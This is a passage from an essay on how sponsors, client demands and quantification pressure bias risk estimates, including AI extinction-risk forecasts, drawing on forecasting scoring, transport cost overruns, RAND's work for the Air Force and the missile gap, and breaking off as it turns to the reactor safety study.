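# How funders, clients and the demand for numbers shape AI risk estimates

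## How an institution can bend a risk estimate

An AI risk estimate is a statement of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a particular harm within a particular period. The harm can range from a successful cyberattack to human extinction. Think tanks, academic survey teams and companies that build AI models produce these estimates, as do forecasting organisations, whose main product is probabilities of future events. Governments, foundations and company boards ask for them to help decide matters such as whether to restrict a model or which research to fund. They usually want a decision-ready number, meaning a single probability, a rating or a comparison with a threshold that they can use directly.

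Published estimates of AI risk differ widely. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor point to a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. The median AI expert there put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, put it at 0.38%, even though the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other. Nothing observable today will settle which group was closer. Analysts were in a similar position when they estimated the odds of reactor accidents, the course of wars and the future of the world's energy supply. The arrangements under which they worked affected their estimates.

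### Scoring a probability

Nobody can score a forecast until its question resolves, meaning that it gets a definite answer. Even then, a single outcome is weak evidence of how good the forecast was. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been a good one. Calibration is measured over many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

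The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. The score rewards both calibration and the ability to distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a treaty will pass, 20% that a bank will fail and 90% that a rocket will launch on time. The treaty passes, the bank survives and the rocket stays on the ground. The squared gaps are (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, and their average is 0.31. Because of the confident miss on the rocket, this forecaster did worse than someone who said 50% every time, who would have scored 0.25.

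The score also discourages forecasters from adjusting their estimates to please an institution. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Her report doesn't affect the first term. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when she reports what she believes. Reporting 40% when she believes 30% adds an average of 0.01 per question, which is small but becomes noticeable over hundreds of resolved questions. Questions that don't resolve carry no penalty, so only other incentives influence what she reports.

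### Funding, client demand and quantification pressure

A sponsor may influence an estimate without asking for a particular result. An analyst who hopes for renewed funding can guess which findings would be welcome, and may lean towards them without noticing. This is hard to show from real cases, because a sponsor may simply have picked people who already agreed with it. To avoid that problem, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues ran an experiment, reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that the experts attended a two-day workshop on the tests, and that each scored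 four files with well-known risk instruments. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. Not every expert showed the bias, and Murrie said most people in the field try to be objective.

A courtroom has two declared sides, so the cue was probably stronger than any in an ordinary research grant. But these experts were filling in standard instruments, which leave less to personal judgement than an open question about the end of humanity.

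Client demand covers the answer a client needs, its form and its deadline. A client deciding whether to grant a licence needs a number clearly above or below a threshold. A client who must defend a policy in public may want a single probability, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did when it commissioned its reactor safety study in the 1970s. A deadline rules out methods that would take longer. These demands determine which parts of the analyst's knowledge the answer can include, though they don't dictate its content.

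Quantification pressure is the push to give a number because a number looks more objective, or is easier to use, than a judgement in words. The historian Theodore Porter gave the classic account of it in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He attributes the spread of numbers to the weakness of the groups that use them, whereas scientists often attribute it to the accuracy of numbers and critics to the ambition of experts to rule. Members of a small group who know and trust each other can rely on skill and tacit judgement. Once strangers, rivals or voters have to accept the result, judgement looks like favouritism, and the group protects itself by following explicit rules that anybody could in principle apply. Numbers produced by such rules are easier to share among people who do not trust each other, which is why Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, calls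 quantification "a technology of distance". On this account, the bodies that rely most on calculation are those most exposed to outside challenge, because a secure elite can simply give its opinion.

Porter's example of accountants shows this mechanism most clearly. In the 1920s and 1930s, leaders of the American profession argued that figures alone often mislead and that the public should rely on an accountant's interpretation. Regulators wanted standard categories because they feared a loss of investor confidence. The accountants largely lost, and set up their own standards board to keep a government agency from dictating everything to them.

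A flood control act of 1936 required the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways, to find that a project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could begin. Friendly congressional committees did not check the figures closely, but electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business, sent representatives to hearings to ask how the Corps had sampled freight traffic and which interest rate it had assumed. The Corps had to spell out its methods in reply. It then quarrelled with another agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, over which of them should build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the balance between irrigation benefits and flood control benefits was to decide the matter, but the two agencies counted benefits differently and got different answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the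 Bureau, and the fight went on for more than a decade. The wish to avoid another such fight led to uniform rules for cost-benefit analysis and the hiring of academic economists to apply them.

Porter explains why institutions adopt numbers but leaves open whether the numbers are any good. The rules never removed judgement either. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the Corps as mixing the objective with the subjective, since it had to look impartial and also respect the habits of Congress. But the same history also gives a reason to quantify. The railways could attack the Corps's benefit figures only because the Corps had produced them. A critic has much less to dispute when an official says a risk is "negligible".

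### Choices that move the number without a lie

Each of these pressures can influence even people who believe every figure they publish. Making an estimate means choosing a question, assumptions, experts and a headline, and usually more than one choice is defensible.

Small changes to a question can change the answers a lot. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey of AI researchers that asked some questions as "by which year will this have a 50% chance of having happened?" and others as "how likely is this within 25 years?". Both framings describe the same probability curve, so a consistent respondent would treat them alike. The respondents treated them differently on every prediction question, and the survey team averaged the results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a later survey with three versions of the extinction question, which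 asked about future AI advances in general, human inability to control advanced AI, and AI advances within the next 100 years. All three are reasonable, and a newspaper would report the answer to any of them as "the risk of extinction from AI".

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 US college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of death by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Nobody was lying in either survey, though specialists with settled views would probably move less.

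A series of plausible assumptions can produce a badly wrong estimate. When Eurotunnel, the company behind the Channel tunnel, sold shares in 1987, its prospectus described a 10% allowance for unforeseen construction costs as reasonable. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, point out that the forecast held only if there were no delays, no new safety requirements, no trouble with contractors or geology, and so on. The World Bank calls this habit the "Everything Goes According to Plan" principle. It misleads even people who mean well, because many likely things are much less likely to all happen together. If ten independent things each have a 90% chance of going right, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

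The choice of experts can matter just as much. In the 2022 tournament, a client who consulted the AI specialists would have got a figure eight times higher than one who consulted the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that both panels lean towards alarm because of who enters each field. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, they say, and forecasting attracts many people who already worry about existential risk. They find the reasons for a lean in the other direction less persuasive, and set them aside because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict AI development, which is a position on policy. A panel of company employees whose shares depend on the next release could easily lean towards calm, and an honest client would want to know about a lean in either direction.

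An institution can also bend a risk estimate by choosing which result to put in the headline. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, and a quarter gave 12% or more. "Experts see a 3% chance of extinction" and "one expert in four puts the risk at 12% or higher" are both true, but the summary that a minister reads will include only one of them.

### Who gains from a low number: transport costs

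Cost estimates for roads and railways are a good place to look for institutional bias because they can eventually be checked against the final cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion in all, and compared the budget at the time of the decision to build with the actual construction cost in constant prices. Promoters of such projects object that early estimates are bound to be rough. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the early estimate is the one decision-makers see, and that honest errors would fall about equally in both directions.

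Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects. The average overrun was 28%, and it varied by type: 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Among the 111 projects with a known year of decision, there was no trend over time, and the paper's conclusion is that underestimation was of the same order as it had been 70 years earlier.

The paper uses these two facts to weigh the possible explanations. Poor data and honest mistakes should produce overestimates as well as underestimates, and the errors should shrink with experience. Natural optimism would explain the direction of the error, but the paper argues that a whole profession is unlikely to have stayed optimistic for seven decades without learning. That leaves economic and political motives. A low estimate gets a project started, which pays engineers and builders and wins a city its share of a limited national budget.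 The penalties for a wrong estimate are slight. The paper also cites Martin Wachs's interviews with American transit planners, who said they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimate and raised its ridership forecast for a local politician.

The study's abstract says that lying best explains the pattern, though the text does not claim final proof. Costs could also overrun without any lying. Suppose ten cities each estimate the cost of a tram line honestly, with errors that run high as often as low, and a ministry funds the three with the lowest estimates. Most of the winners will be cities whose errors happened to run low, so the finished lines will overrun on average. This kind of selection cannot account for Wachs's planners, and it is hard to reconcile with seventy years without improvement, since better methods should have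 reduced the errors. But it probably accounts for some of the gap. It would also fit the smaller overruns on roads, because in the United States formulas distribute most highway money and fewer road projects have to win a competition. The study offers that contrast only as speculation.

Which explanation is right matters less to someone reading an estimate than knowing that the error leans in one direction. The reader can guess that direction from who needed the project to go ahead.

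### Forecasters who care about their reputation

Forecasters can distort their numbers even when no client wants a particular answer. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models forecasters who want to look well informed. Everyone has the same initial expectation about some quantity, and each forecaster also has private information, which is more accurate the more talented she is. She publishes a forecast, and once the true value is known, the market judges her talent by comparing the two.

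Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, while one forecaster's own research points to 6%. She trusts the two equally, so her honest forecast is 4%. If she publishes that, clients who assume she is being honest will infer that her research pointed to 6%, and will later judge her by how close that inferred figure was to actual growth. Her own best guess for growth is 4%, so she wants them to infer 4% instead. She therefore publishes 3%, halfway between 2% and 4%, moving towards the consensus purely to look competent.

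Clients who understand this will start to correct for it, which gives the forecaster a reason to shade her estimates further, so precise honest reporting cannot last. In equilibrium, when clients read forecasts correctly, the forecasts are unbiased on average but imprecise, closer to "higher than most people think" than to "4%". A client who insists on a precise number may therefore get one that is less informative than it looks.

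The same paper has a second model, in which forecasters compete in a contest and only the winner gets a prize. This distorts forecasts in the opposite direction. Someone who forecasts near the consensus has to beat many rivals with nearly the same number, so each forecaster moves further from the consensus than her information justifies. Which model applies depends on the audience, since a consultant who needs steady work has reason to stay near the consensus, while a commentator who needs attention has reason to leave it.

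Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the reputation model in a laboratory. As it predicts, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed that reports were truthful. They also found two patterns that standard theory had not predicted, so the model only partly predicts what people do. The effect of uncertainty is mildly encouraging for AI forecasts, since a weak consensus influences reports less. But AI forecasters do not all face the same consensus. Narayanan and Kapoor say that among people who work on AI safety, a high P(doom) (the informal name for one's probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe) has become a way to signal commitment. Shading towards the local consensus would raise the number there and lower it among sceptics. The model also assumes that the audience learns the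 outcome in time to compare it with the forecast.

### Five quiet years

Events mostly do not show in time whether an estimate of AI catastrophe risk is accurate. Suppose one person puts the risk at 10% per century and another puts it at 1%, and the risk is the same every year. The first person thinks a century without catastrophe has probability 0.9, so five such years have probability 0.9^0.05, or about 0.995. For the second, the figure is 0.99^0.05, or about 0.9995. Both expect five years without catastrophe, so five such years would barely help to show whose estimate is better.

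An observer who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right would now give the first person a 49.9% chance of being right. After a century without a catastrophe, that would fall only to about 48%. The observer would need more than 3,000 quiet years to favour the second person by 20 to 1. The two people's Brier scores would also be nearly the same. On the question "will there be a catastrophe within five years?" they would give about 0.5% and 0.05%. If nothing happens, their scores differ by less than 0.00003, whereas the forecaster with the treaty, the bank and the rocket lost 0.04 on her best answer.

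A forecaster's track record on other questions is not enough to show that she estimates small probabilities well. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts except that she never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take roughly a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably which forecaster is better, and about a hundred million for the logarithmic score, another common scoring rule. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that then happens, so anyone unsure of a small probability has a reason to round it up.

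One reasonable reply is that a constant yearly risk is an assumption made for the arithmetic, and hardly anybody who worries about AI believes in it. They expect the danger to grow with the abilities of AI systems, so they also make predictions that resolve much sooner, about the pace of progress or the first serious incidents. If AI progress keeps surprising someone, we have a reason to discount what they say about its limits. That is true, but skill at short-term predictions may not carry over to extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed the 2022 tournament when 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes, all of them short-term. A forecaster can be right about next year's benchmark scores and badly wrong about what follows from them. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, the forecasting researchers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock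 (2022) describe the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

### Four questions for each case

Because outcomes are so little help in checking a risk estimate, a reader has to look at how it was produced. Four questions cover most of what the reader needs to ask, and they apply to estimates for dams as well as for AI models.

Who paid? This includes who could have stopped paying, and whether the analysts had anywhere else to go.

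Clients normally need a risk estimate for a decision that somebody has to make by a set date, and often one answer would be awkward for them to receive.

An estimate given as a range may have become a single figure in the summary, or a page of reservations may have become a rating. It helps to know who made the change.

Anyone with the final accounts can check a railway's cost estimate, but an estimate of extinction risk may be checkable only by a rival group with access to the same model and data, or by nobody.

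## RAND and the Air Force: analysis paid for by one client

The RAND Corporation, which now also estimates AI risks for governments, began as the research arm of a single military service. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces in the Second World War, wanted to keep the civilian scientists who had helped plan its bombing campaigns. In October 1945 he met engineers and executives from Douglas Aircraft, and by March 1946 Project RAND was a separate division of the company, working under an Air Forces contract. Within two years it employed more than 200 professionals.

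Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, explains that Douglas managers feared losing aircraft orders because housing RAND looked like a conflict of interest, while the researchers felt out of place in a firm devoted to products. In May 1948 RAND became an independent nonprofit corporation, helped by a large interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation. It no longer belonged to a company that sold aeroplanes to the Air Force, but it still depended on the Air Force for money. According to Prasad and Schneider, in *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*, the Air Force supplied 95% of RAND's outside funding at the start.

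### What the client could and could not control

The contract promised the Air Force "independent objective analyses", and its terms were loose. *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*, in Invention & Technology, recounts that RAND could begin research on its own initiative and turn down Air Force requests that did not suit its staff. Ed Barlow, who joined in 1948, recalled in Digby's *Early RAND* (2001) that RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, believed the Air Force should not tell RAND what to study, when to have a result or what the answer should be. These are the fond memories of former staff, but several of them describe the same policy.

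The Air Force also controlled RAND's budget, its access to secrets, without which RAND could do little, and the definition of its job. An Air Force regulation required RAND to recommend "preferred" methods of air warfare. In a talk around 1955, RAND explained that both parties understood the word as economists do. A method was preferred if it did a given job at the lowest cost or gave the most capability for a given budget, which left out the question of whether the job needed doing.

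By then a group of senior officers was meeting RAND twice a year about its research. When the group listed the problems the Air Staff wanted studied, RAND had already begun or scheduled work on most of them. RAND took this as evidence that it understood its client's needs, but it could equally mean that RAND had adopted its client's priorities. RAND's right to refuse work had limits too. When the Air Force asked for logistics research, RAND replied that it had almost no competence in the field and suggested another organisation. The Air Force insisted, and RAND set up a logistics programme.

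### How a systems analysis works

RAND's main product was systems analysis, which INFORMS's *RAND Corporation* defines as a systematic comparison of courses of action by their expected costs, benefits and risks. It grew out of wartime operations research, in which scientists had improved the use of existing equipment, such as by finding better ways to fly a bomber fleet. Systems analysts also had to choose equipment that nobody had built yet, for use against an enemy who would respond.

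The analyst starts with an objective, such as the ability to destroy a certain set of targets. She then lists the alternatives, which might be different mixtures of aircraft, bombs and bases, and works out what each would cost over its lifetime. To compare them, she needs a measure of effectiveness, a quantity that stands in for the objective, such as the number of targets destroyed. She also needs a model, which is a set of equations or a computer simulation that takes an alternative and a list of assumptions and returns a value for the measure. She can then look for the alternative that scores highest within a fixed budget, or the cheapest one that reaches a fixed score.

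RAND argued for the method on the grounds that nobody is an expert on the whole of such a problem. An engineer may know engines and an economist may know costs, but no one person's intuition covers engines, costs and Soviet air defences. A model lets each specialist contribute what he knows. The weakness is that somebody must choose the objective and the measure before the calculation begins, and if they choose badly, even a sound model will optimise the wrong thing.

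### Paxson's cheap bombers

RAND's first large systems analysis, led by the mathematician Edwin Paxson, was a study of how to bomb the Soviet Union. His team finished it soon after the news of the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. The calculations covered more than 400,000 configurations of bombers and bombs. Paxson measured damage per dollar and assumed a campaign of a single strike.

The best answer on those terms was a huge fleet of cheap, mass-produced bombers much like those of the Second World War. Air Force officers, nearly all of them pilots, hated it. They had hoped the best answer would be an aircraft far more advanced than anything then flying.

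The officers had good reason to doubt the answer. As Hounshell points out, the study ignored how little fissile material the United States had for making bombs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a cheap bomber costs $1 million and gets through to its target half the time, while an advanced one costs $3 million and gets through nine times in ten. With $90 million the Air Force could buy 90 cheap bombers, of which 45 would get through, or 30 advanced ones, of which 27 would. But if the country has only 30 bombs to carry, 30 cheap bombers would deliver 15 of them and 30 advanced bombers would deliver 27. (This leaves out decoys, which Paxson's report also recommended.) Damage per dollar is therefore a misleading measure when bombs are scarcer than money.

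RAND's staff used the term "specification problem" for the difficulty of knowing exactly what an analyst should maximise. A second broad study, on air defence, did not solve it either. After finishing that study in 1951, RAND gave up hope of a general science of air warfare and turned to narrower problems where the gains might be large.

### Wohlstetter's bases

One of the narrower problems came from the Air Force. Its first jet bombers had a short range, so many needed overseas bases to reach the Soviet Union. In 1951 the Air Staff asked RAND for help choosing the sites. According to RAND's *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996), the Air Force expected a list of bases that would make the bombers as effective as possible. Its planners assumed they would have enough warning to get their bombers away first.

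Albert Wohlstetter, who led the work, did not accept the assumption. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) compared the distances from the bases to four kinds of place: their targets, favourable entry points into Soviet defences, their sources of supply, and the places from which the Soviet Union could attack them. They worked out how these distances together affected the cost of extending the bombers' range, the cost of supply, and losses in the air and on the ground. A base near the enemy is close to its targets but also close to the places from which it can be attacked.

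An internal paper shows how much depended on the choice of measure. In *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) noted that a bomber force could fly over 2.5 times as many strikes from overseas bases as from the United States in the same period. They wrote that the importance of this advantage depended on how the campaign unfolded over time. A high strike rate is worth a lot in a long campaign and much less if the first exchange decides the war.

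Their ratio also shows how easily the overseas force could lose its advantage. Suppose the home-based force has a strike rate of 1 and the overseas force a rate of 2.5. If a surprise attack destroys 60% of the overseas bombers and none of those at home, the overseas rate falls to 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, equal to the home rate. Any heavier loss puts the home force ahead. A planner who expects to strike first leaves out these losses, so he will always prefer the overseas bases.

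Wohlstetter's team therefore recommended basing the bombers so that enough would survive a Soviet attack to strike back. That meant keeping them in the United States, refuelling them in the air, and abandoning or hardening many overseas bases. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the Strategic Air Command (the Air Force's nuclear bomber force), resisted. Prasad and Schneider write that he feared losing authority over the bombers to the rest of the Air Force, and that he proposed several alternatives, none of which removed the vulnerability. Wohlstetter bypassed him and took the recommendations to the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, and General Nathan Twining, who accepted them. By RAND's own account, the study eventually saved the Air Force billions of dollars.

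Both studies gave the Air Force results it did not want, but they fared differently. This was partly due to the quality of the work, because Wohlstetter's question was small enough for his team to check the assumptions that mattered. The Air Force had also asked the question, and its chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, had the work sped up in 1952. After the first phase, the team briefed its results throughout the Air Staff and at several commands, according to a follow-up report by RAND.

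Paxson's cheap bombers also disappointed pilots throughout the service, whereas Wohlstetter's plan threatened mainly the Strategic Air Command. His plan let the Air Force keep its nuclear mission and gave it a reason to buy tanker aircraft. Officers in other commands had little to lose by supporting it. Wohlstetter's success is good evidence that RAND could contradict a powerful general, but weaker evidence that it could have persuaded the Air Force to accept a smaller role.

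Readers also took Wohlstetter's argument further than he had. After a general criticised a later article of his, he replied in *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, that he regarded overseas bases as "indispensable". The criticised article had discussed only one of their functions at length, supporting the nuclear deterrent, and had mentioned the others briefly.

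### RAND's warnings about its own method

People at RAND disagreed about how far to quantify war even before it was a separate corporation. At a meeting in December 1946, the statistician Samuel Wilks argued for staying close to hard data, such as the number of weapons and their physical effects, because every step away from such data made the results less reliable. Olaf Helmer wanted methods for making decisions when the data were poor. The group chose an approach closer to Helmer's. Hounshell credits that choice with some of RAND's best research, but it also meant RAND would produce numbers about things nobody had measured.

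By the late 1950s RAND was circulating lists of the ways such work goes wrong. The physicist Herman Kahn and the mathematician Irwin Mann wrote a memorandum called *Ten Common Pitfalls* in 1957. One of the pitfalls they described was becoming more interested in the model than in the world it is supposed to represent. RAND's *Pitfalls of analysis* (1959) similarly argues that formulating the problem is crucial, that no optimisation can be complete, and that the question matters more than the model. Quade's *Some Problems Associated with Systems Analysis* distinguishes pitfalls inherent in the problem, such as choosing a measure and handling things that are hard to quantify, from those the analyst introduces, including bias.

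RAND also gave these warnings to the Air Force. In about 1955 some 60 officers and civilian scientists came to Santa Monica for a course on the uses and limits of systems analysis. RAND's researchers also developed ways to show how shaky a result was. In studies of spare parts, where demand was hard to predict, they used sensitivity analysis, which means changing a model's inputs within their plausible range to see how far the result moves. They reran the analysis under several possible futures and looked for policies that did tolerably well in all of them. A decision-maker who sees these results, and not just the winning alternative, knows which assumption to argue about.

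### The missile gap

Sensitivity analysis could not help when everyone was guessing at the same unknown fact. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. For the next four years American officials argued about how many ICBMs it was building and whether it would soon have far more than the United States, a fear known as the missile gap.

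The official forecasts were National Intelligence Estimates. The CIA drew them up with the intelligence branches of the armed services, and any of these agencies could record a dissent. In the estimate of August 1958, the agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. In August 1960 they could not agree on a single forecast, so they gave three.

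| Forecast of Soviet ICBMs, August 1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |

The services' forecasts followed the order their budget interests would suggest. The Air Force wanted money for many land-based missiles and a new bomber, the B-70, and a big Soviet arsenal was the best argument for both. The Navy was building submarines to carry its Polaris missile. It argued that a modest number of weapons hidden at sea would deter an attack however many missiles the Soviet Union had, and a panic over ICBMs would have sent money elsewhere. The Army wanted more ordinary troops and had the same reason to prefer a low figure.

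American reconnaissance satellites settled much of the argument. The CIA's Corona programme recovered its first film from orbit in August 1960, and during 1961 its photographs covered enough Soviet territory to show that the expected missile sites were not there. The estimate of September 1961 put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Even then the Air Force dissented, preferring a figure of about 50. Historians now think the Soviet Union had about four.

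The agencies' budget interests explain the order of their forecasts better than the size of the error. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its figure for mid-1961 was nearly 40 times too high. The Army and Navy had reasons to want a low figure, and theirs was still about 12 times too high. Before Corona, analysts had photographs of only part of the Soviet Union, so they estimated what its factories could produce and assumed that its leaders would want to produce it. But the first Soviet ICBM was enormous and awkward to launch, and the Soviets built few of them while they waited for a better design. Comparing the agencies' interests would have helped a reader in 1960 rank the forecasts, but even the lowest was far too high, and rivalry between the services would not have exposed the assumption that all three forecasts shared.

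Hounshell writes that RAND's research and several of its researchers helped to shape John F. Kennedy's position on defence in the 1960 presidential campaign, and especially to promote what he calls the "trumped-up" missile gap. The Air Force gave RAND wide access to its intelligence, which helped the researchers to study Soviet forces but also exposed them to the Air Force's view of the enemy. RAND staff had also argued for the kind of satellite that disproved the gap. Richard Raymond proposed a design that would return exposed film to earth in a capsule. The Air Force objected, mostly because it wanted pictures in real time, and changed its mind only after Sputnik. The CIA then took over the project.

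### The Air Force tries to rein RAND in

By the end of the 1950s RAND had annoyed the Air Force several times. When the Air Force commissioned a study to show that the Navy's Polaris missile was inferior to Air Force bombers, RAND concluded that Polaris was better. In 1959 another RAND study challenged the B-70. The Air Force froze RAND's budget that year. Prasad and Schneider presume that the disputes were one reason, but the Air Force's budget was also shrinking, so the freeze is not clear evidence of punishment.

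Relations grew worse when Robert McNamara became secretary of defence in 1961. He brought RAND researchers into the Pentagon and used budgeting methods that RAND's economists had developed for the Air Force, which had rejected them. His office also paid for more and more RAND research, which often contradicted the Air Force's position. The Air Force had created RAND as its adviser and now saw it helping a civilian secretary to overrule the service.

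Meanwhile Congress was pressing the Air Force to spend less on outside consultants, and Eugene Zuckert, the secretary of the Air Force, tried to tighten control over RAND. In April 1962 his deputy, Max Golden, spent more than an hour looking for a compromise with Collbohm. Collbohm held that the Air Force could either give RAND what it wanted or see it close immediately. Golden reported to Zuckert that he had accepted the old terms "with a gun at our head".

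George Tanham, who worked in RAND's Washington office, remembered what is probably the same dispute. Over martinis, Collbohm told him that he would close RAND if the secretary did not give in the next day. Tanham protested that he and others relied on RAND for their income, but Collbohm did not change his mind. The next morning Collbohm came back smiling because the secretary had agreed.

The threat worked because the Air Force had come to depend on RAND almost as much as RAND depended on its money. Few organisations with a single funder are in that position. It also worked because RAND's president was willing to put several hundred jobs at risk and the secretary believed him.

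### More sponsors

RAND was already finding other customers. By 1959 the Air Force's share of its outside funding had fallen to 68%. Other funders included the Atomic Energy Commission, NASA, the Defense Department's research agency ARPA and the Ford Foundation. Collbohm wanted RAND to stay with military work, and in 1965 he declined a government request for research on teaching. But in July 1966 the trustees voted to move into social research, and the next year they pushed him out. By 1972 almost half of RAND's projects concerned social science.

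Other sponsors should have made it less risky for RAND to offend the Air Force, but they also gave it more people to offend. Each client expected a different standard of work, and new contracts took longer to arrange. When New York's mayor hired RAND to study the city's police, RAND found that fewer than 5% of officers charged with a crime or with abusing a citizen received anything worse than a reprimand. The findings leaked to the press, and the police came to believe that RAND spoke for the mayor. Pressure from the police unions forced RAND to withdraw its proposals. Prasad and Schneider argue that experiences like this made RAND more cautious about what it published.

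Threats to RAND's research sometimes came from outside the Air Force, even when it paid for most of the work. In 1958 a RAND paper on the historical conditions of surrender led senators to accuse the government of planning for defeat, and the Senate voted 88 to 2 to ban federal money for studies of an American surrender. No sponsor had complained about the paper's finding, and the politicians who objected to its question had little interest in the study itself.

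### Candid answers and narrow questions

RAND's record supports the view that stable, loosely directed money protected its analysts. They told the Air Force, a service run by pilots, to buy cheap bombers, told its most famous general that his bases were unsafe, and told it that the Navy had the better missile. RAND also refused to let a government sponsor attach a two-page rebuttal to a pessimistic report on the strategic hamlet programme, a scheme to protect South Vietnamese villagers from the Vietcong. The sponsor dropped the demand after a vice-president, speaking for Collbohm, told it in 1962 that RAND would do no more work for it if it insisted. A consultant who depended on the next contract would have found it harder to do any of this.

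The histories of these episodes come largely from RAND and its former staff, who have reason to remember the brave ones. They are a poor guide to the questions nobody asked, which left no reports. Some evidence survives, though. By 1960 Barlow was tired of Air Force problems and asked Collbohm if he could work on something else. Collbohm replied that he could, but there would be no money to pay him. Barlow also remembered an understanding that staff would not discuss their findings outside Air Force circles. This was more a matter of loyalty than a rule, since RAND published about a hundred unclassified papers a year and its classified results were officially available to the other services.

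The client's rivalries affected RAND's agenda from the start. The Air Forces ordered RAND's first report, on satellites, in 1946 because the Navy was working on the same subject. RAND had three weeks to write it and delivered it two days before the Navy's version. The report was excellent and anticipated space flight by more than a decade. But an analyst can be honest about satellites without being free to ask whether the Air Force, rather than another service, should run them.

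Some critics attribute the narrowness of RAND's work to its methods and staff. Chalmers Johnson, a political scientist, argues in *A Litany of Horrors* that most RAND analyses were mathematical deductions, rarely based on concrete research into how societies work, and that this led RAND to serious errors on Vietnam. Hounshell argues that researchers who saw the Soviet Union as a mortal threat repeatedly made assumptions that influenced which problems they chose and how they approached them. On that view, the Air Force didn't need to press its beliefs on people who had joined because they shared them. A wider range of funders would have done little to reduce this bias if they had all hired from the same pool.

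Historians disagree about how far military money changed science. Paul Forman holds that it altered the content of American physics, while Daniel Kevles and Roger Geiger reply that it mostly paid for more of what scientists were already doing. The two positions are easier to reconcile for RAND, because its contract gave analysts a great deal of freedom over their answers and much less over their subject. Wohlstetter was free to question the first-strike assumption, and a ban on doing so would have damaged his study more than any other limit. A study of whether the country needed so large a bomber force would have been a much harder test of the arrangement.

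Even when a new sponsor paid, RAND's candid findings did not always reach the top. In 1964 McNamara kept asking who the Vietcong were and what motivated them, and the Pentagon paid RAND to find out. Guy Pauker, who set up the project, recalled that by December the researchers had analysed more than 300 interviews, many with prisoners and defectors. They concluded that the Vietcong were highly motivated and would be very hard to defeat. An assistant secretary of defence heard the briefing, but McNamara's staff never took it to McNamara. In early 1965 Collbohm put another researcher, Leon Goure, in charge of the interviews, and Goure reported that American bombing was devastating the enemy's morale. McNamara asked Goure to brief him every time he came back from South Vietnam.

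## The US reactor safety study: a promoter asks for a probability

The Air Force wanted RAND's analyses mostly for its own decisions, whereas the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wanted an estimate it could show to others. The AEC both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and by 1970 it badly needed to convince the public that a serious reactor accident was very unlikely. In 1972 it recruited an outside scientist to lead the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which would calculate the probability of such an accident.

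### A frightening report with no usable probability

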